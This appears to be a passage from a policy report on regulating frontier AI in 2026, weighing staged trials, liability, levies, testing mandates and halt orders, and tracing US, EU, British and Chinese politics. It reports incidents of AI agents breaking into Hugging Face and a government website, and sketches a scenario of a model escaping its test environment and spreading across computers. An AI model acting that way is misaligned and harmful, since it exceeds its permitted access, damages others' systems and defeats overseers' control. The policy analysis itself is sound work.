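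Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build an economic model of such disagreements. A developer can release its AI to everyone at once, or try it on a limited number of users first and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. A larger trial is more likely to show how much harm the AI does, but exposes more people. Liability produces the best result when developers and the public hold the same beliefs and developers can pay damages in full, but it fails when developers are more optimistic than the public.

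A tax based on officials' own estimate would do better, but a single rate would lead more optimistic developers to run larger trials, and officials cannot see how optimistic each developer is. If officials based each developer's rate on its stated beliefs, developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

The best size for the trial, in number of users, is

*κ* × (*α* × *Λ* × *N*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

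up to a maximum of *κ*, the number of users that guarantees an informative result. *N* is the whole population, and a lower *α* means that small trials teach more. *Λ* compares what the information would be worth later with the cost of exposing one more user now. If *κ* and *N* are both a million, *α* is 0.5 and officials put *Λ* at 0.2, they want a trial of 10,000 users. A developer that puts *Λ* at 0.6 wants 90,000.

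Guerreiro and colleagues propose that officials cap the trial at 10,000 users, review the results, and then approve the AI or order its withdrawal. This works without anyone knowing what the developer believes, and even if the developer could not pay for the harm. If officials are confident from the start that the benefits exceed the harm, they skip the trial and allow full release. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar trials since the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began using them in 2015.

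The result depends on judging every outcome by the public's beliefs, which the regulator in the model shares. The model therefore doesn't cover cases where officials are wrong, such as an approval system that keeps useful products off the market because the people running it exaggerate the danger. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out races between developers, and the harm from a trial grows in proportion to the number of users. But an AI model that escapes during testing could harm millions of people before it had any customers.

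An earlier version of the paper, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), instead found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and favoured combining tests with liability. Because the ranking changed this much between versions, it is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for choosing which law to pass.

Officials also have to decide how long to wait. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a 2024 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which delay is useful because society learns about the risk of disaster over time. Suppose an AI would bring benefits of 10 a year for ten years if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 150 instead. If a year's wait would reveal which it is, waiting gives up 9 in expected benefits and avoids an expected loss of 15. For a use where the possible loss is only 50, waiting avoids an expected loss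 of just 5, which is less than the benefits given up. The sensible policy is to adopt AI gradually, starting with the uses where a failure would do the least damage.

Delay is less attractive if people learn about the harm only by using the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite a model by Gans (not the Gan whose race models appear in earlier sections), in which this kind of learning can justify faster adoption if society can reverse that adoption. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when researchers can study a danger in a laboratory, and a small trial makes more sense when the danger appears only in use.

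### The case for no new instrument

Supporters of markets and liability point out that AI companies already face lawsuits over defective products, deception and injuries caused by carelessness. Liability makes companies pay for harm that has happened, whereas regulation restricts products because of harm that officials predict. If the prediction is wrong, the public loses the benefits of those products and may never learn of the loss.

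They add that developers understand their models better than officials do, and can change a precaution in a week when a regulator might need a year. Rules also burden small companies the most, and the largest companies may come to influence the regulator. Voluntary commitments avoid both problems. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that Anthropic voluntarily chose the kind of limited trial their model supports when it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

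Insurance would give somebody besides the developer a financial reason to check how careful the developer is. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge careless developers more, and unlike an official, it loses money if it misjudges them. Bornstein and Bedi mention Ball's (2025) proposal for voluntary certification, which would protect certified developers from some lawsuits, as the original version of California's SB 813 would have.

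These arguments are convincing for faults that are common, traceable and small enough that the developer can afford to compensate the victims. Customers notice an unreliable chatbot, and insurers can learn from thousands of small claims. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two broadly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. They see the American reliance on lawsuits as consistent with that view.

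Catastrophes meet none of these conditions. Insurers have no past claims to learn from, and some major ones have tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies. A supporter of markets could argue that an insurer's refusal is a useful warning, but a developer can ignore it unless the law requires insurance. Such a law would be a new instrument.

Protection from lawsuits can also undo the benefit of liability. In the example with two developers, suppose meeting the standard of 1 protected the high-risk developer from being sued. That developer would then cut its spending on care from 6 to 1, and the combined cost of its care and expected harm would rise from 34 to 99. Certification is safer if it counts as evidence of care in court but does not end the case.

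### Three cases

| Question | Too little alignment research | Developers that test unequally | A model that has escaped its test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Probably years | Months | Hours |
| Size and reversibility of the harm | Could be catastrophic | Could be catastrophic for the most capable models | Unknown, and may be growing |
| Who knows how to avoid it | Nobody yet | Developers, with some help from officials | The developer and the owners of the computers involved |
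| Measurement | Poor | Pass or fail on agreed tests | Poor at first |
| Disagreement about the risk | Wide | Wide | Not worth settling first |
| Ability to pay, and chance of a lawsuit | No victim to sue yet | Enough for ordinary faults | Enough for a limited break-in |
| Instrument to use first | Public funding | A common minimum test | A halt order |

**Too little alignment research.** Nobody knows how to make a highly capable model reliably do what its developer intends, so officials cannot require developers to do it. A tax on failing to do it would need a measure of success that does not exist. Courts can't help either, since no victim can sue over research that nobody did. Public funding doesn't require a known method, a measure of success or a plaintiff. The government only has to find researchers who can work on the problem, and it doesn't have to persuade developers that the danger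 is real.

Research funding will not be enough once a method exists. Suppose a new method costs each developer $15 million a year to use and saves it $10 million, but spares the public $100 million of expected harm. No developer that cares only about profit will adopt it. The government would then need to subsidize each developer by more than $5 million a year or make the method compulsory. The rule has to come last, because officials who write it too early may force everyone to use a method that does not work. Until then, they can pay for independent trials to find out whether promising methods work and what each one costs.

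**Developers that test unequally.** Suppose two developers test each new model for 12 weeks and three test for only two. The three may be rushing to beat competitors, or they may believe their models are safe. Liability would have little effect on developers that expect no accident. A levy on computing power would cost those that test for 12 weeks as much as those that test for two. A minimum testing requirement would apply to all five, whatever they believe.

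The minimum testing time has to apply to each model, not to the industry average. The five developers already test for six weeks on average, so a law that required a six-week average and let companies trade the difference would change nothing.

Officials should specify what a test must be able to detect, because a developer could fill any fixed number of weeks with easy tests. They also need competent testers, so they should pay for testers and agreed methods before making the tests mandatory. If a model's danger is still uncertain after testing, officials can allow a limited release and decide on full release when they see the results. Liability should remain in force throughout, so that a developer that knows of an unusual danger has a reason to do more than the minimum.

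**A model that has escaped its test environment.** Officials should order the developer to stop the model, cut its network connections and cancel any passwords it could use. A tax or a new testing rule would come far too late. If an escaped model starts on one computer and doubles the number it controls every six hours, it has 16 after one day and more than 65,000 after four. Officials also have to warn the owners of other computers, because an order to the developer does not stop copies running elsewhere.

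The order should require the company to preserve its records of what the model did. Investigators need them to find out whether the cause was one company's mistake or a weakness that other developers share. If the cause was a badly configured server at one company, the order can end once the company has fixed it and somebody independent has checked the fix. If every developer uses the same faulty isolation software, officials should pause that kind of test across the industry until they have all replaced it.

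The government should turn to slower instruments only after that. The owners of the damaged computers can sue, and a large developer could probably pay for the damage from a limited break-in. Regulators can write an isolation standard based on what investigators found, and the government can fund research if nobody knows how to isolate such a model reliably. But a halt order works only if the legal power, the people on call, the developer's means of shutting the model down and the monitoring that reveals an escape are all in place before the escape happens.

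### Combining instruments in the right order

Mandatory testing needs the most preparation because it requires testers and the power to act on what they find. A government that passes a testing law before it has both may get only paperwork. It can charge developers a small fee before it has either. Faivre and Cen note that a tax can use existing filing, collection and audit systems, so officials could begin collecting the fee while still hiring testers.

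A corrective tax and a ceiling on the size of training runs can also make up for each other's weaknesses. A rich developer can pay the tax and carry on, while a ceiling gives developers no reason to stay well below it. If officials use both, they can set the tax for ordinary runs and rely on the ceiling to prevent extreme ones.

As officials learn more, they should be able to replace strict instruments with lighter ones. A new kind of model might need a limited trial and approval at first. If years of use show that its failures are small, traceable and affordable to compensate, officials could drop the approval and rely on liability. They might also learn that the danger is greater than they thought, so the law should let them tighten the rules too. It should also set dates for reviewing each rule, because a regulator has little reason to volunteer that its approval is no longer necessary.

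## Why governments choose the instruments they do

A government's choice of instrument usually depends on existing laws, who would have to pay, what has recently gone wrong and what other countries are doing, as well as on which instrument fits the problem. For each of these influences, the table gives a claim that events could contradict.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Governments use the legal powers they already have | They write new laws first, or leave strong existing powers unused |
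| The few who would pay for a measure resist it more strongly than the many who would gain support it | The few lose, or ask for the measure themselves |
| Visible incidents open the way to compulsion | An incident leads to nothing compulsory, or compulsion comes without an incident |
| Rivalry with other countries weighs against anything that slows domestic developers | A government slows its own developers, or helps its rival's |

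### Using the powers at hand

President Trump began his second term with an order in January 2025 that revoked the previous administration's AI policies. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) traces the change in policy from that order to the one he signed on 2 June 2026.

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

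Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a 2018 statute to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to two models. This doesn't conflict with the administration's decision to rule out licensing under its new framework, because Section 3(c) limits only its own section, and Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by law.

Other agencies have used existing powers to act without a vote in Congress. The Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, as Lau and colleagues report.

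The claim explains which instrument officials use when they are in a hurry, but not why they decide to act. The Commerce Department had its export powers all year but used them against one developer for only 18 days. The claim also doesn't explain why California and New York wrote new frontier-safety laws. It fits the federal executive best, because a president who wants quick results can't wait for Congress.

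### Few payers, many beneficiaries

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. A 3% levy on a developer with $40 billion of revenue would take $1.2 billion a year, or about $3.50 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The developer could profitably spend hundreds of millions to defeat the levy, while a citizen who spent an evening writing to Congress in support of it would give up time worth more than $3.50. She would also get the benefit even if she did nothing, so the free-riding that limits safety work also limits campaigns for it.

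Developers have increased their lobbying. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' filings total $5.79 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). At the rate POGO reports, the three companies would together spend $30 million a year, a fortieth of what one developer would pay under the levy above.

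Telephone calls to Trump may have influenced the June order more than lobbying spending did. He had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with a voluntary review of up to 90 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) relays Semafor's reporting that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks each called him in the hours before the ceremony, and he cancelled it. The final order allows 30 days for review, whereas industry executives had wanted about two weeks and security officials 90 days.

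Tech Times also cites a source who credits Sacks with the wording against compulsory licensing. But *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports the same prohibition in the May draft. The calls therefore seem to have shortened a voluntary review, not prevented a compulsory one.

OpenAI had supported the 90-day version, so the companies that would bear the cost were divided. They were also divided in the 2026 primaries, where two networks of political committees linked to AI companies spent $50.7 million, according to an Intercept investigation that Arab48 (2026) retells. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, favours lighter regulation, while Public First, which received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours stricter rules. In one New York district, spending for and against Alex Bores, the state legislator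 behind the RAISE Act, reached $21.3 million.

The existence of Public First shows that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Companies also lobby for measures that could make cooperation on safety easier. According to Infobae, OpenAI's latest lobbying disclosure includes antitrust protection for competitors that share information. This protection could let developers warn one another about dangerous faults, but they could also abuse it to limit competition.

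Congress has not passed an AI levy, which is consistent with Olson's argument. But this is weak evidence for it, because Congress has not passed the main frontier-safety bills either, including those that would cost developers much less.

### When the many win

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states favoured new limits or requirements on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to the final count in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Technology companies and their allies lost almost everywhere despite spending far more than local campaigns. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by the group Data Center Resistance that they outspent those campaigns by about 100 to 1, though the group may have exaggerated the ratio.

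Many of the measures were modest. Several apply only to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. Others were outright bans, which passed in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

These results fit Olson's reasoning about what makes a group organise, though they contradict the idea that a few rich companies always beat a large public. The neighbours of a proposed data centre live close together and worry about their own electricity bills, water and noise. A ballot measure also lets them decide the matter without persuading a legislature. The people who would gain from safer models are spread across the world, and most will never know which accident a safety test prevented.

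National polls also leave it unclear how much voters worry about dangerous models. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two, the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking about dangerous models and how many about electricity prices. An August survey cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) found 75% opposed to data centres in their own communities. This is support for limits on local construction, which would slow training only if companies couldn't build elsewhere.

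Open spending by AI companies may have become a political liability. The two political networks cut their spending to about $8.5 million before the general election, and The Intercept links the cut to public opposition. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by AI political committees.

Share ownership could shift the balance the other way. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and an opinion article in Common Dreams argues that any pause will become harder once pension funds hold them. Tens of millions of households would then have something to lose, but each would have only a small stake, so on Olson's reasoning, opposition to a pause would probably come from fund managers and the companies.

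### Why a levy and a safety rule travel separately

In Congress, different committees write taxes and safety rules. Tax bills go to Ways and Means in the House and to Finance in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act, which would require outside assessments of the largest developers, went to House Energy and Commerce. House Science handled the bill to establish the federal testing centre in law, and the appropriations committees decide how much public money the centre gets.

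A bill that taxed developers, spent the money on safety research and required testing would need the agreement of several committee leaders, any of whom could delay it. This may be one reason the AI tax bills reserve no money for safety work, though their sponsors' concern about jobs probably matters more. A fee that only covers the cost of regulation, such as the FRONTIER Act's registration fee, is easier to pass because the committee that writes the rules can usually include it.

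A single committee for AI could bring these subjects together, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some of the next committee chairs opposed a select panel because it would take subjects away from them. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, had not ruled out a select panel as of October. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December Democrats chose Chuck Schumer over him as their leader. Schumer has not taken a position on a joint committee.

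Committee rivalry fits none of the four claims well. It can block a measure that has public support, legal authority and little opposition from industry, because no committee wants to give up control of it.

### What the July break-in changed

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both developed from drafts written before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The incident did not produce either Act, although both appeared soon after it, on 23 July 2026.

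The incident had a clearer influence on later bills. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited it when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Their bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two other proposals that would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar also returned to a bill they first introduced in 2023. An incident can therefore revive an old proposal and change its subject, but none of these bills had become law by early December.

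The White House responded with a promise instead of a law. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments. Each company is to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack or access computer systems in unintended ways;
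2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. have an outside auditor or evaluator check them independently;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the wording about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The break-in at Hugging Face probably influenced what the companies promised, but the promise remained voluntary.

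Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, does not define who counts as independent and does not require companies to publish the audits. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

The accord now has some deadlines. On 3 December, companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. Outsiders will at least be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor, even if they never see the audit.

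Elsewhere, an incident has been neither necessary nor sufficient for governments to choose compulsory measures. California and New York had passed their frontier-safety laws before the July break-in, whereas Australia announced compulsory evaluations after an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Most likely, an incident speeds up governments that already want to act and gives reluctant ones a reason to announce something milder.

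### Rivalry with China

Trump said he withdrew the May draft because he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of the American lead over China, Lennett reports. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had made the same argument to him, even though the review was voluntary. After meeting President Xi in September, Trump rejected wider cooperation on AI, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," as quoted in Common Dreams.

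Trump had other reasons besides rivalry for opposing a slowdown. In September, Amodei called for slower progress, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Trump replied on 14 September that strong regulation would drive the industry into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. An official who doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to slow down for safety, even without a rival.

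The episode also fits poorly with the claim about concentrated payers, because several companies that would have borne the cost asked for the slowdown and the government refused. Their request makes sense if each company wants to slow down only when its competitors do. But a chief executive commits to less by making a public statement than by supporting a particular bill with penalties, so such statements are weak evidence of what the companies would accept.

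Rivalry can also lead a government to restrict a domestic developer, as the export order against Anthropic shows. Officials feared that Chinese companies would copy Anthropic's models, so they cut off foreign access, which in practice cut off everyone else too. It is more accurate to say that rivalry discourages governments from slowing all domestic developers and encourages them to keep technology from the rival.

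Chip exports contradict even that version. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records in Lau and colleagues show that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A government guided only by rivalry would be unlikely to do this. Olson's argument explains it better, since Nvidia had a great deal to gain and the harm to national security would be spread across everyone.

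### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union chose compulsory rules largely because of its existing powers. Its institutions can regulate products across the single market, but they have a small budget, and EU tax laws generally need the agreement of every member state. The EU can therefore adopt a testing duty much more easily than a levy or a large research programme. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so an incident doesn't explain the Act.

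Rivalry helps to explain the dispute over the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Most of the affected companies are American, which lowers the cost to European industry. France and Germany, which had promising developers of their own to protect, resisted binding rules for these models in the final negotiations in 2023. Australia, which like the EU has no leading frontier developer, fits the same pattern. California is an exception because it regulates developers based in the state even though they could move to Texas.

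Britain has relied on public funding and voluntary cooperation. Competition for investment explains this better than a lack of legal power, since a British government with a parliamentary majority can create new powers more easily than an American president can. The AI Security Institute also depends on companies for early access to their models, so ministers have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

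China has required providers of many public-facing generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register since 2023. The rules extend an older system for controlling online content, so existing powers explain the choice well. They exempt research and development that companies do not offer to the Chinese public, which is consistent with wanting to avoid slowing domestic developers. Olson's argument is harder to check in China because companies and citizens have few public ways to oppose a measure.

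### The position in December 2026

The next Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there.

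In the US Senate, some instruments need fewer votes than others. Under budget reconciliation, a simple majority can pass measures on taxes and spending, but not rules whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A Democratic majority could therefore pass an AI levy without Republican votes, whereas a testing law or a power to halt models would normally need 60 votes. The president could veto any of these measures.

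Among the incoming members of Congress, Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent safety agency and a ban on superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing models. A new House caucus on AI safety has co-chairs from both parties and more than two dozen members.

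The two parties agree most readily on measures that address voters' immediate complaints or restrict China. On 9 November, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres. Jeffries and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, both supported adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill, although Johnson had said in September that Congress should not rush AI legislation.

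States can act without Congress, and Lau and colleagues expect that they may move faster. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Many of the winning candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance.
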